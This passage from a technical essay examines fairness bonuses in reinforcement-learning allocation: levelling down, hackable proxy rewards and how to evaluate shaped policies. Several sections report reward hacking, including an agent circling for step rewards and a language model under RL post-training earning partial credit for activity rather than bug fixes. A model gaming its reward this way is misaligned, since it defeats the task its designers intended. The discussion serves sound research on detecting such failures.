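| Plain PPO | 106 | 6.83 | 6.4 |
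| Fair-PPO, third setting | 106 | 6.98 | 6.6 |
| SOTO | 240 | 9.10 | 3.8 |
| FEN | 223 | 11.76 | 5.3 |

The policy that treats 69 patients is the fairest by the gap alone, and SOTO is among the least fair. Dividing the gap by the number of patients treated reverses the order. This correction is rough, since rewards also depend on waiting times and on which ward a patient reaches, but it shows how strongly the number of patients treated affects the comparison.

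If a hospital treats 80 per cent of unimpaired patients and 60 per cent of impaired ones, the gap is 20 points. If it halves its service to both groups, the rates fall to 40 and 30 per cent and the gap falls to 10 points. Likewise, if the dispatcher cut the quiet day's outcomes from (24, 4) to (12, 2), the gap would fall from 20 to 10. At λ = 1.5 the score would rise from −2 to −1, even though B would lose half of its benefit. A ratio such as the Jain index wouldn't change.

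An impaired patient would probably be better off in SOTO's hospital, which treats 80 per cent of all arrivals, than in one that treats 23 per cent. The published tables are not enough to confirm this or rule it out, because they give the gap between the groups but not each group's results.

La Malfa and colleagues think Fair-PPO narrows the gap by relieving overcrowding. The hospital must admit everyone, so the policy sends many patients to backup wards, which are less suitable but have shorter queues. They add that a smaller gap goes with shorter waits for an escort, which impaired patients need. Their figures support this only in part. The policy with the smallest gap sent 44 per cent of patients to backup wards, against 38 per cent under plain PPO. But its patients waited slightly longer for an escort, 4.07 minutes against 3.94, and far fewer of them received treatment. The waiting times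 fit the explanation only when compared with those under FEN and SOTO, which were about 4.5 minutes.

The second setting is better evidence for the method because it narrowed the gap by 3 per cent while treating almost exactly as many patients as plain PPO. Without a measure of the variation between training runs, one can't tell whether such a small difference is real.

The baseline is uncertain too. In a second table, which compares patients of the same priority, plain PPO treated only 64 patients a day instead of 106, perhaps because the figures come from a different training run. Against a baseline of 64, the policy that treated 69 wouldn't have reduced volume. The Fair-PPO policies in the second table also treated about 64. They narrowed the gap among low-priority patients from 8.10 to between 7.44 and 7.63, but slightly widened it among medium-priority patients. The large difference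 in volume from FEN and SOTO appears in both tables.

### Paying to avoid a loss

A designer who wants a smaller gap without making anyone worse off may need outside funding. In *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) estimated this cost for air pollution. They studied which of 459 American coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases. The outcome was the death rate among people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, in about 35,000 postal districts. They compared the poorest quarter of districts with the rest.

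Nearly every scrubber saves lives in both groups, because the wind carries pollution to rich and poor districts, but the better-off districts gain more on average. A planner can't direct a scrubber's benefit to one group, so narrowing the gap means choosing different plants. The fair policy did not prioritise the plants where scrubbers would do the most good, and the better-off districts gained less than they would have under a policy that maximised total benefit.

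The method guards against pure levelling down by minimising the gap only among *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning those for which no alternative would help one group without harming the other. The better-off group can still lose if the poorer one gains, so Kim and colleagues required the better-off districts to gain at least as much as they would under the policy with the largest total benefit.

The floor was expensive. Scrubbers for all 459 plants would cost about $49 billion. The fair policy needed at least 30 per cent of that sum to give the better-off districts what they gained from the most beneficial use of 20 per cent, a difference of roughly $5 billion. It needed at least 60 per cent to match their gain at 50 per cent. The floor also left a larger gap between the groups than the fair policy did without it, and the difference was substantial when the floor was based on the 50 per cent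 budget. Even with more money, the planner had to choose between protecting the better-off districts and equalising the benefits.

### Rates that improve when fewer people ask

A worst-off bonus is safe from levelling down only if its metric measures real benefit. Many systems use the share of requests served, which a policy can raise by reducing the number of requests counted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and move up the rankings.

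Suppose people in B request 20 deliveries a month and receive 4, a rate of 20 per cent, while A's rate is 60 per cent. After many refusals, half of B's customers stop asking, so the next month B makes 10 requests and again receives 4. Its rate has doubled to 40 per cent and the gap has halved, but B has received no more parcels than before. The gap penalty shrinks and the worst-off bonus grows. If an episode is long enough for customers to become discouraged, a learned policy could raise its score by refusing B's early requests.

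The fixed denominators that Chen and colleagues used in their delivery study remove this incentive, because the rate is calculated by dividing by the number of orders the designer expects rather than the number that arrive. But if the designer updates the expected number from recent orders, it will still fall as discouraged customers order less, though more slowly.

Two rates with the same numerator can also give opposite impressions. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) compares the share of prisoners who are innocent with the share of innocent people who are in prison. Suppose a group has 1,000 innocent members, and 10 of them are in prison with 10 guilty members, so half of the prisoners are innocent. If the courts convict 80 more guilty people, that share falls to 10 per cent, although the same 10 innocent people are still in prison. The share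 of innocent people in prison stays at 1 per cent, so a designer who wants to reduce wrongful imprisonment should use that rate.

### Gains for the easiest members of a group

A policy can raise B's total and still neglect the people in B who need help most. Suppose B consists of two villages, and a slot yields 2 units in the nearer village and 1 in the remote one. With a worst-off bonus at λ = 1, the best policy gives four slots to A, six to the nearer village and none to the remote one, for outcomes of (12, 12). Dividing B's six slots evenly between the villages would reduce B's total to 9 units and the score from 36 to 30.

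The bonus depends on B's total and not on who within B receives it, so the policy serves whoever in B takes the least effort to serve, as the efficient policy did when choosing between A and B. The floors that Eaton and colleagues set in their small network have the same weakness. A visit to any point in a group counts towards that group's floor, so a policy can meet the floor by visiting one point and never the others. Making each village its own group would solve the dispatcher's problem, but it would have the drawbacks of smaller groups described earlier.

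### The case against levelling down

A preference for the cases where a change reduces performance least also explains why levelling down is common in classifiers, the programs that sort people into categories such as high and low risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that most fairness measures don't specify the level at which the groups should be equal. Developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that makes them equal. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy least, because many of them are wrong anyway. Raising the disadvantaged group all the way would mean changing more certain decisions too. Raising that group part of the way and lowering the other to meet it loses less accuracy.

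Their main example is a program that predicts the risk of lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. A developer can first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk. More of them will then have unnecessary scans, but doctors will find more cancers. At some point further changes would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap between the groups may remain. The developer can still close it by reclassifying uncertain white patients as low risk. Doctors will then miss more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient will be better off.

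Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by running standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each result they present, the toolkit narrowed the gap by improving the figure for one group and worsening it for the other. They caution that the usual reports can't show whether the second group's loss was necessary, and these reports often reduce the two groups' figures to a single difference, which hides who gained and who lost. They also cite a study of image-recognition programs by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods found fewer true cases in every group.

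Whether a loss is necessary matters even more when the groups compete for something scarce. Diagnosing cancer in one patient doesn't prevent a diagnosis in another, so worse predictions for white patients never help Black patients. But on a busy day, the dispatcher can raise B from 0 to 12 only by taking slots from A. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do nothing for the other group, such as the six slots left empty on the quiet day.

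Mittelstadt and colleagues object first to the harm itself, which in medicine can be fatal. They also object to what levelling down expresses. When a court ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to public pools, but Black residents had gained nowhere to swim, and the city had made clear that it preferred no pools to shared ones. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that most theories of justice, including most egalitarian ones, value people's welfare as well as equality. They say the field has adopted a stricter view, which values only equality, without arguing for it, because differences are easy to measure.

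As a remedy, they propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group to reach a certain rate instead of requiring equal rates. Lowering A's rate then does not help meet the requirement. They tested this on census records used to predict income. As the required selection rate rose, the program selected more women until their rate equalled men's, then both rates rose together. Requiring equal rates had reduced the rate for men.

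A minimum rate is the floor from the previous section, applied to rates. For the dispatcher, a floor of 4 units for B leaves the quiet day at (24, 4). But for a given degree of equality, a minimum rate usually sacrifices more accuracy, and it can require more resources. A screening program could meet any minimum detection rate by flagging everyone, but a hospital would then have to scan everyone flagged. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and argue that levelling up needs extra money and staff for follow-up. Where nobody provides them, a floor may be impossible to meet, just as no policy could give B 6 units on the quiet day.

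Besides the view that equality is good in itself, there are practical arguments for accepting levelling down in some cases. One is that entrenched privilege can be too expensive to extend to everyone. Some American colleges spend far more on men's football than they could afford to spend on every sport, so equal treatment of women may require a lower common standard. Another is that levelling down can put pressure on those in power. When same-sex couples sought the right to marry in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's law was settled. Gay and lesbian residents supported the step, which was temporary and meant to benefit them. Similarly, a developer could worsen a program's results for the favoured group so that nobody would buy it until it worked for everyone.

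In each of these cases, someone chose the loss for a stated purpose and could explain how it might eventually help the disadvantaged group. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers of fair classifiers rarely choose losses this way or explain them. A gap penalty that leaves six slots empty also has no such purpose unless the designer supplies one.

### When one reward can stand in for another

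A fairness score is safe to maximise if it never rises while the thing it stands for falls. Skalse and colleagues examined when this is possible. They call two rewards *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other, and *unhackable* if no switch can. B's outcome and the gap penalty are hackable, because moving from (24, 4) to (0, 0) shrinks the gap but leaves B worse off.

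Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open set*, such as the set of all randomised policies. Containing an open set roughly means that training can adjust the probability of every action slightly in any direction. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is constant, they must rank every policy identically. So a score that ranks policies differently from B's outcome will, in at least one comparison, rate a policy that is worse for B above one that is better for B.

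The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. In an open set, these frequencies can change in every direction. Unless the two rewards amount to the same weighting, some change raises one and lowers the other.

Randomising between policies can create a conflict between the worst-off bonus and what B receives, even when the policies themselves show none. Suppose a dispatcher has three policies for a busy day, which give B none, three or six of the ten slots and A the rest. B receives 0, 6 or 12 units. A worst-off bonus capped at 6 is worth 0, 6 and 6, so it is never higher for a policy that gives B less. If the dispatcher instead draws lots, giving B six slots on 60 per cent of days and none on the others, B averages 7.2 units, more than the 6 it gets from three slots every day. But the capped bonus averages only 3.6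 under the lottery, compared with 6 for three slots every day.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible reward, or only those that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. With a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, there is always another reward that is unhackable without being equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this second result, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. A reward that isn't constant can then rank the policies in only two ways, one the reverse of the other. Even when an unhackable reward exists, a particular fairness bonus may not be one.

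The theorem applies to a bonus paid at the end of each episode if the state includes the running totals. It doesn't directly cover a score computed from average outcomes, because such a score isn't a weighted sum of action frequencies.

Its definition is also strict. Even the worst-off bonus fails as a stand-in for B's outcome, because the bonus is higher at (12, 12) than at (0, 20) although B's outcome is lower. Few designers would object to that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues that "reward hacking" should apply only when a reasonable proxy leads to a poor result by the true standard. Skalse and colleagues concede that a hackable reward may never cause trouble, since training might not reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

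A proxy reward may diverge from the true reward only late in training. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by other researchers in which the two rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a fairness score is safe to maximise further. Skalse and colleagues recommend using proxy rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it.

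## Testing the shaped policy against the unshaped objective

The shaped score adds output and fairness together, so the designer can't tell from a higher score which of the two improved or who benefited. To find out, the designer has to run the finished policy on new episodes, with learning switched off, and measure its output with the original reward alone. Bahrpeyma suggests safeguards such as separate evaluators and human audits for rewards that a policy might exploit, but adds that none of them replaces this final check. With a fairness bonus, the designer also has to measure what the worst-off group gained, because the designer was willing to give up some output for that gain.

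### Setting the limits first

Before training starts, the designer should write down the largest acceptable loss of output and the smallest worthwhile gain for the worst-off group. Suppose the dispatcher may lose at most 7 of its 30 units a day, and the worst-off group must gain at least 6. A designer who sets these limits after seeing the results can nearly always find some that the preferred policy meets.

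The limits, unlike λ, determine whether the result is good enough to use. Many people would accept losing 1 unit of output to give B 2 units, but the required gain is 6. Both limits should be in units rather than percentages, because B starts with nothing and any gain would be an infinite percentage improvement.

### The policies to compare

A trained policy's results mean little without others to set beside them.

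| Comparison policy | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Trained at λ = 0 | How much output is possible without the bonus |
| Trained at several positive weights | Whether and where the policy responds to the bonus |
| Trained with the same instalments but a final potential of zero | Whether the bonus changed the goal or only the course of learning |
| A simple rule, such as taking turns | Whether training achieved anything that a rule could not |

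The policy trained at λ = 0 may be poor, so the designer should measure losses from the highest output that any policy in the comparison achieves. Sometimes the designer can calculate an upper limit instead. Dehghan and colleagues did this for a simulation in which tasks compete for four resources, by calculating how much value a planner could obtain if it knew every arrival in advance and could accept fractions of tasks. No real policy can exceed that figure, and their best one reached 97.8 per cent of it.

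The version with a final potential of zero cancels the instalments with a deduction at the last slot, so its best policy still gives everything to A. If this control serves B about as often as the policy trained with the full bonus, the instalments are probably influencing a policy that hasn't finished learning, and more training may undo the effect. If B is served only under the full bonus, the changed objective is the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because a large deduction at the end can make learning harder. When the whole bonus comes at the end of the day, the control receives no extra reward and is the same as training at λ = 0.

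Some algorithms adjust λ during training, as the dual update does. For these, Bahrpeyma advises including a run with λ frozen, which would show whether changing λ affects the result.

Taking turns gives each group five slots, for outcomes of (15, 10), and needs no training. At λ = 0.6 it scores 25 + 6 = 31, and a learned policy could beat that by only 0.2 at most. In some problems a learned policy does worse than a simple fixed rule. Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, trained DQN, a standard algorithm, to set the transmission power for each user of a simulated radio cell. With three users it delivered 2.72 bits per channel use, with a Jain index of 0.74. Giving every user the same constant power delivered 3.07 bits, with an index of 0.91. The difference in throughput wasn't statistically significant,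 but constant power treated users more evenly. With five users, DQN did slightly worse than choosing power levels at random.

The task was learnable, since a simpler method that predicted only the immediate reward delivered 4.01 bits with three users and had an index of 0.92. Power settings in this simulation don't affect later radio conditions, so DQN's predictions of future rewards could only add errors. Without the constant rule and the simpler method in the comparison, a reader might have taken DQN's results as the best available balance of throughput and fairness.

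All the trained policies need the same number of training episodes and the same number of tuning attempts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) shows how much this can matter. A language model wrote extra rewards for small navigation puzzles and simulated robots, then revised them after trial runs. For a one-legged hopping robot, the revised rewards led to an average return of 472, compared with 453 for the ordinary reward. But the trial runs had used up to 600 episodes on top of the budget of 1,000. With 1,600 episodes, the ordinary reward led to a return of 882.

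### What to record

The designer should test every policy on the same new episodes and report the raw output, each group's outcome, the worst-off group's outcome and the bonus in separate columns. The table gives the dispatcher's results, including those of a poorly trained run that follows the equal policy on two days in three. On the other days, it gives A six slots and leaves the remaining four empty.

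| Policy | Total output | Average outcomes (A, B) | Worst-off outcome | Weighted bonus, λ = 0.6 | Output plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at λ = 0 | 30 | 30, 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Final potential zero | 30 | 30, 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Trained at λ = 0.6, optimal | 24 | 12, 12 | 12 | 7.2 | 31.2 |
| Trained at λ = 0.6, poor run | 22 | 14, 8 | 8 | 4.8 | 26.8 |
| Taking turns | 25 | 15, 10 | 10 | 6 | 31 |

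The worst-off outcome here is the average of each day's lower outcome. The designer should also report the lower of the two average outcomes, because a large difference between these figures is a sign of all-or-nothing days like those of the coin-flip policy.

Without discounting, the extra rewards logged in each episode should add up to the weighted final bonus, or to zero in the control with a final potential of zero. A larger sum means that the policy can collect extra reward without improving the final outcome, perhaps by opening and closing the gap between the groups. Bahrpeyma recommends testing for such profitable cycles and for rewards that leak through the final state. It also helps to plot raw output and the bonus separately throughout training, next to an outside criterion such as B's outcome.

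### When a policy fails its own objective

The poor run loses 8 units of output, which is over the limit of 7. It scores 22 + 0.6 × 8 = 26.8 on the shaped objective, while the efficient policy scores 30 despite giving B nothing. A policy that maximised the shaped objective would score at least 30, so training has failed. The 8 lost units therefore do not measure the trade-off between output and fairness, and a designer cannot conclude from them that fairness reduces output too much.

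The earlier loss bound leads to the same conclusion. An optimal policy can lose at most λ times the fairness it gains, which here is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 units, but this run lost 8. Giving A six slots and B four would also provide the worst-off group with 8 units, and total output would be 26. Half of the loss is therefore due to poor training rather than to helping B.

This check works for any pair of policies in the comparison. Taking turns beats the poor run on both output and the worst-off outcome, so it scores higher at every weight. At a weight of zero, the check can also expose a badly trained baseline, like the one in the WQMIX test described earlier.

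A policy can pass the check and still fall short of the optimum. For example, outcomes of (18, 8) score 30.8, above the efficient policy's 30 but below the best possible 31.2. The designer also has to calculate the score with the same discounting and timing that training used. If a policy does well on the discounted score but badly on the undiscounted one, training worked but the discount factor changed the goal, so the remedy is to change the reward. A policy that does badly on the discounted score needs better training or better information, such as the running totals.

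A loophole in the reward shows a different pattern: the shaped score is high, but the policy does poorly on the original task. In one of Wang and colleagues' puzzles, a program had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave it 0.02 for every step forward, and it learned to walk in circles, completing the task about 5 per cent of the time. Their software flags a possible loophole when the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 per cent.

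Such a flag is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong. In a small test on another puzzle, with three runs per version, switching this flag off raised the success rate from 71 to 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms had prompted revisions that made a good reward worse. The loss bound needs no such thresholds, but it can detect only failed training. On the quiet day described earlier, the policy that leaves six of A's slots empty passes this check easily, because it is optimal for a badly chosen gap penalty.

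### A bonus that never reaches the policy

A programming error can leave the bonus out of training. The dispatcher would then learn the efficient policy and score 30, the same as the policy trained at λ = 0, so comparing their shaped scores would not reveal the error.

An error of this kind affected FairDICE, the method of Kim, Lee and colleagues whose maze results appeared earlier. FairDICE learns from records of past decisions. It weights each recorded action by how much it contributes to a fair balance between objectives, and trains the policy to imitate the actions with the highest weights. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to reproduce the published results and found that the code for the simulated robots multiplied two lists of numbers in the wrong way, which gave every action the same weight. The policy therefore imitated all the recorded actions equally,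 and the fairness calculation had no effect. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error.

The replication confirmed the results on small tasks with discrete choices, where the code was correct. FairDICE learned to reach three goals about equally often, and more often than the random policy that produced its data. Raising α made the results fairer and slightly reduced the total. Raising β, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, brought the policy closer to plain imitation. Adema and colleagues could reproduce these results only after Kim and colleagues sent them the code, because the original paper left out important details.

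The robot results did not hold up after Adema and colleagues corrected the code. The error had prevented β from having any effect, so FairDICE's performance barely changed over a wide range of β and the method appeared unusually robust. With the corrected code, performance depended heavily on β, and most values gave worse results than plain imitation. With the best β for each dataset, FairDICE was about as good as imitation in most cases and clearly better in one. Finding those values required testing the policies in the simulator, and a hospital working only from past records could not safely run such tests on patients.

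A control without the fairness term would have exposed the error, since its results would have matched FairDICE's. Comparing very different weights would also have helped. For the dispatcher, raising λ from 0.6 to 1 leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer should compare weights whose best policies differ, such as 0 and 10. The robot tasks may also have been a weak test of any method for balancing objectives. Adema and colleagues suspect that imitation did so well on them because most of the recorded policies behaved alike.

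The robot tests used the average of the actions the policy might take, although the paper describes a policy that samples its actions at random. Sampling made performance significantly worse. The difference could be even greater in an allocation problem. Suppose a policy gives the day's only slot to B with probability 0.6 and to A otherwise. Software that always picks the most likely action would give it to B every day, and A would get nothing. The designer therefore has to test the policy in the form that people will encounter.

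### Seeds and intervals

Each training run starts from random settings and uses a random series of episodes. A number called a *seed* controls this randomness, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce policies that treat groups very differently.

In the four-resource simulation, Dehghan and colleagues included a network without some of the constraints of their main method. It had to decide which of four classes of task to accept. The service rate for the worst-served class was about zero in four of the five seeds and about 37 per cent in the fifth. The average was 7.4 per cent, with a standard error of 7.4 percentage points, which was not close to the result of any individual run, so a designer should report the result for every seed as well as the average.

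This network, which was trained without a fairness bonus, starved the class and was also inefficient. It achieved only 78 per cent of the upper limit on value, compared with 89 per cent for a rule that accepted tasks in order of arrival whenever they fitted. The best network reached 98 per cent and served every class at a rate of about 44 per cent. A designer who had trained only the first network might have added a fairness bonus to solve a problem that better training would have removed.

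Five good runs would not have ruled the problem out. A method that starves a group in 45 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of producing five good runs in a row. At 95 per cent confidence, ten good runs rule out failure rates above 26 per cent, and it takes 59 to rule out rates above 5 per cent. The failure rate matters if the designer plans to retrain the policy every month, because each new run could fail.

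A designer who will keep using one finished policy mainly needs more test episodes. Over 200 test days, the dispatcher's poor run would have an average shaped score of about 26.8, with a standard error of 0.44. The approximate 95 per cent interval, 25.9 to 27.7, is far below the efficient policy's 30, so an unlucky set of test days can't explain the result.

Comparisons are more precise when all the policies face the same conditions. Iradukunda and colleagues used the same ten seeds and sequences of radio conditions for every method, then analysed the differences seed by seed. They estimated the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed differences and records how much their average varies. DQN's throughput ranged from 0.62 to 3.70 bits across the seeds. A version that stored its values in a table had a similar average, but its standard deviation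 was about 24 times smaller, so someone who trained each method once could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

The designer should compare the whole interval with the limits, not only the average. If the estimated loss is 6 units but the interval runs from 4 to 8, the designer can't yet conclude that the policy meets a limit of 7. A difference that isn't statistically significant is also poor evidence that the bonus causes no loss, because a test with few seeds can miss a large one.

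Choosing the best of several weights adds a bias, since part of the best weight's lead is probably due to luck. Adema and colleagues dealt with this by choosing β with five seeds and reporting the results from five others. A designer can choose λ the same way.

### Other measures and changed conditions

A policy tends to do well on the measure it was rewarded for, so the designer should pick at least one other measure before training. For a gap penalty, the lowest outcome is essential because it exposes levelling down. For the worst-off bonus, the designer might add the share of each group's need that the policy meets.

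Measures can disagree without anything being wrong. The equal policy gives each group 12 units but divides the slots four to six, so a measure that counts slots would score it as less fair than taking turns. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which measures must improve and which are only for information.

Changes in demand are a harder test. Suppose the dispatcher has learned a fixed timetable of four slots for A and then six for B, which is optimal on a normal day at λ = 0.6. One day B can use only three slots. The timetable wastes the other three, so the outcomes are (12, 6) and the score is 18 + 3.6 = 21.6. A policy that adapted to the change would give A seven slots, for outcomes of (21, 6) and a score of 30.6. The timetable scores below the efficient policy that day, but a designer who tested it only on normal days would have found nothing wrong.

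Group sizes can change too. Suppose A and B have 15 members each and each group receives 12 units, or 0.8 per person. If five people then move from B's district to A's and the group totals stay the same, A receives 0.6 units per person and B receives 1.2. A bonus based on group totals would not change, even though A is now the worst-off group per person.

Changing the episode length can reveal differences between policies that look identical in the standard test. If the vans stop running after four slots, the timetable gives outcomes of (12, 0), while a policy that keeps the groups roughly level all day gives (6, 4). After ten slots, both reach (12, 12). In a longer day, the running totals can also exceed any that occurred in training, and the network is not guaranteed to choose sensibly when they do.

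Policies that learn from past records also need to be tested on biased records. Adema and colleagues trained FairDICE on data in which 80 per cent of visits went to one of three goals and 10 per cent to each of the others. FairDICE still did better than a method that maximised the total, but its Jain index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 when the data were balanced.

In another simulation, a program repeatedly divided one unit of benefit among five overlapping groups with 100 members in all, and groups that had received more tended to get better options later. FairDICE came close to a fair reference policy when it learned from random past decisions, but failed when those decisions had always favoured the same group. A service that has neglected group B for years is likely to have similarly one-sided records.

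### Asking the people affected

A policy can score well on every formula used to evaluate it and still seem unfair to the people it serves. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) compared a formula's predictions with people's ratings. In a virtual bakery, a simulated robot assigned two kinds of cookie-decorating job to a participant and a teammate, which was a program that participants believed was a person in the next room. One version of the robot maximised output, and the other received a reward at the end for evening out how well the jobs matched each team member's skills and preferences.

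The formula predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7 for the second robot. The six participants gave it 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for the efficient robot, and their teams decorated 22 per cent fewer cookies with it. Chang and colleagues concluded that the most capable people wanted more of the work they did best and didn't get it because the formula evened out skills.

They then designed a new reward that weighted efficiency at 70 per cent and equity at 30 per cent. The equity part compared how much preferred work each person received in proportion to their skill. In a second study, seven participants rated the new robot 5.00 and the efficient one 4.86. Output was 11 per cent lower with the new robot. Four participants also said which robot they would choose next time, and two chose each.

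This is weak evidence that the new reward was better. Chang and colleagues ran no statistical tests because they had so few participants. The efficient robot's rating rose from 2.67 to 4.86 between the studies, although its reward had not changed. The different mix of teams or the clearer instructions may therefore also explain the new robot's higher rating. Participants also worked with the efficient robot first, which may have affected how they judged the second one.

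A more serious problem is that the second study collected opinions only from the more capable member of each team. The less capable teammate was a program and gave no rating. It never got the job it did best under the efficient robot, but got that job in 3.6 of eight rounds on average under the new robot. Surveying only group A about the dispatcher would create the same problem.

A better survey would include members of both groups, report their answers separately, and vary the order in which they experience the policies. A low rating from A would be inconclusive, since people may dislike losing slots they are used to having. A low rating from B would be more troubling, because if B's outcome has risen from 0 to 12 units and its members notice no improvement, the units may not measure what those members need.

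### Judging the result

How to judge the shaped policy depends on whether efficiency is the whole goal or fairness is part of it. If efficiency is the whole goal, the fairness bonus is only a learning aid, and the shaped policy's raw output must at least match that of the best policy trained without the bonus. The equal policy fails this test, however much it helps B, because it produces 24 units and the best policy trained without the bonus produces 30.

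Extra rewards can improve a policy's performance on the original objective. On the larger version of Wang and colleagues' key-and-door puzzle, the program succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time when trained with the original reward alone and 97.6 per cent with the revised extra rewards. On a puzzle with four connected rooms, however, it succeeded 27.2 per cent of the time with the original reward alone and no more than 23.3 per cent with any of the extra rewards.

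Training can also look more stable without getting closer to the goal. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes trying to train a 14-billion-parameter language model to fix bugs in real software projects. At first, the model earned a reward only when its changes passed the project's tests, which almost never happened. Within about 30 training steps, its answers had shrunk to about four tokens. Later runs gave partial credit for actions such as running commands and changing the code, and used a modified training algorithm. The last of these runs remained stable until Verma stopped it at step 146.

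By then the average reward had stayed near 0.18 for most of the run, and only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that partial credit helped to keep training going by giving the model something to learn from, but that it rewarded activity rather than fixing bugs. The run used only about 280 tasks, and Verma thinks they were too hard for a model of this size, so even better-chosen partial credit might not have been enough. The extra rewards made training more stable but did not make the model better at fixing bugs, as measured by the tests it was meant to pass.

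If fairness is part of the goal, a lower output can be acceptable. The designer first checks that training has worked, then applies the limits set at the start. For the dispatcher, those limits were a loss of at most 7 units and a gain of at least 6 for the worst-off group.

| Policy | Output lost | Gain for worst-off group | Verdict if efficiency is the whole goal | Verdict if fairness is part of the goal |
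|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | Accept | Reject, because B gains nothing |
| Trained at λ = 0.6, optimal | 6 | 12 | Reject | Accept |
| Trained at λ = 0.6, poor run | 8 | 8 | Reject | Retrain before judging the trade-off |
| Taking turns | 5 | 10 | Reject | Accept |

The poor run would need retraining even if the designer had set the limit on losses at 8 units. It would then have met both limits, but giving A six slots and B four would benefit the worst-off group just as much and produce 4 more units of output.

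Two policies remain acceptable when fairness is part of the goal: the optimal policy at λ = 0.6 and taking turns. The optimal policy gives the worst-off group 2 more units than taking turns but produces 1 unit less in total. At the designer's weight of 0.6, its advantage is only 0.2 units (0.6 × 2 − 1), which might not justify the work of training, monitoring and explaining a neural network. A learned policy that adapts could have a much larger advantage on days when demand varies, so the designer should compare the two on those days before choosing.
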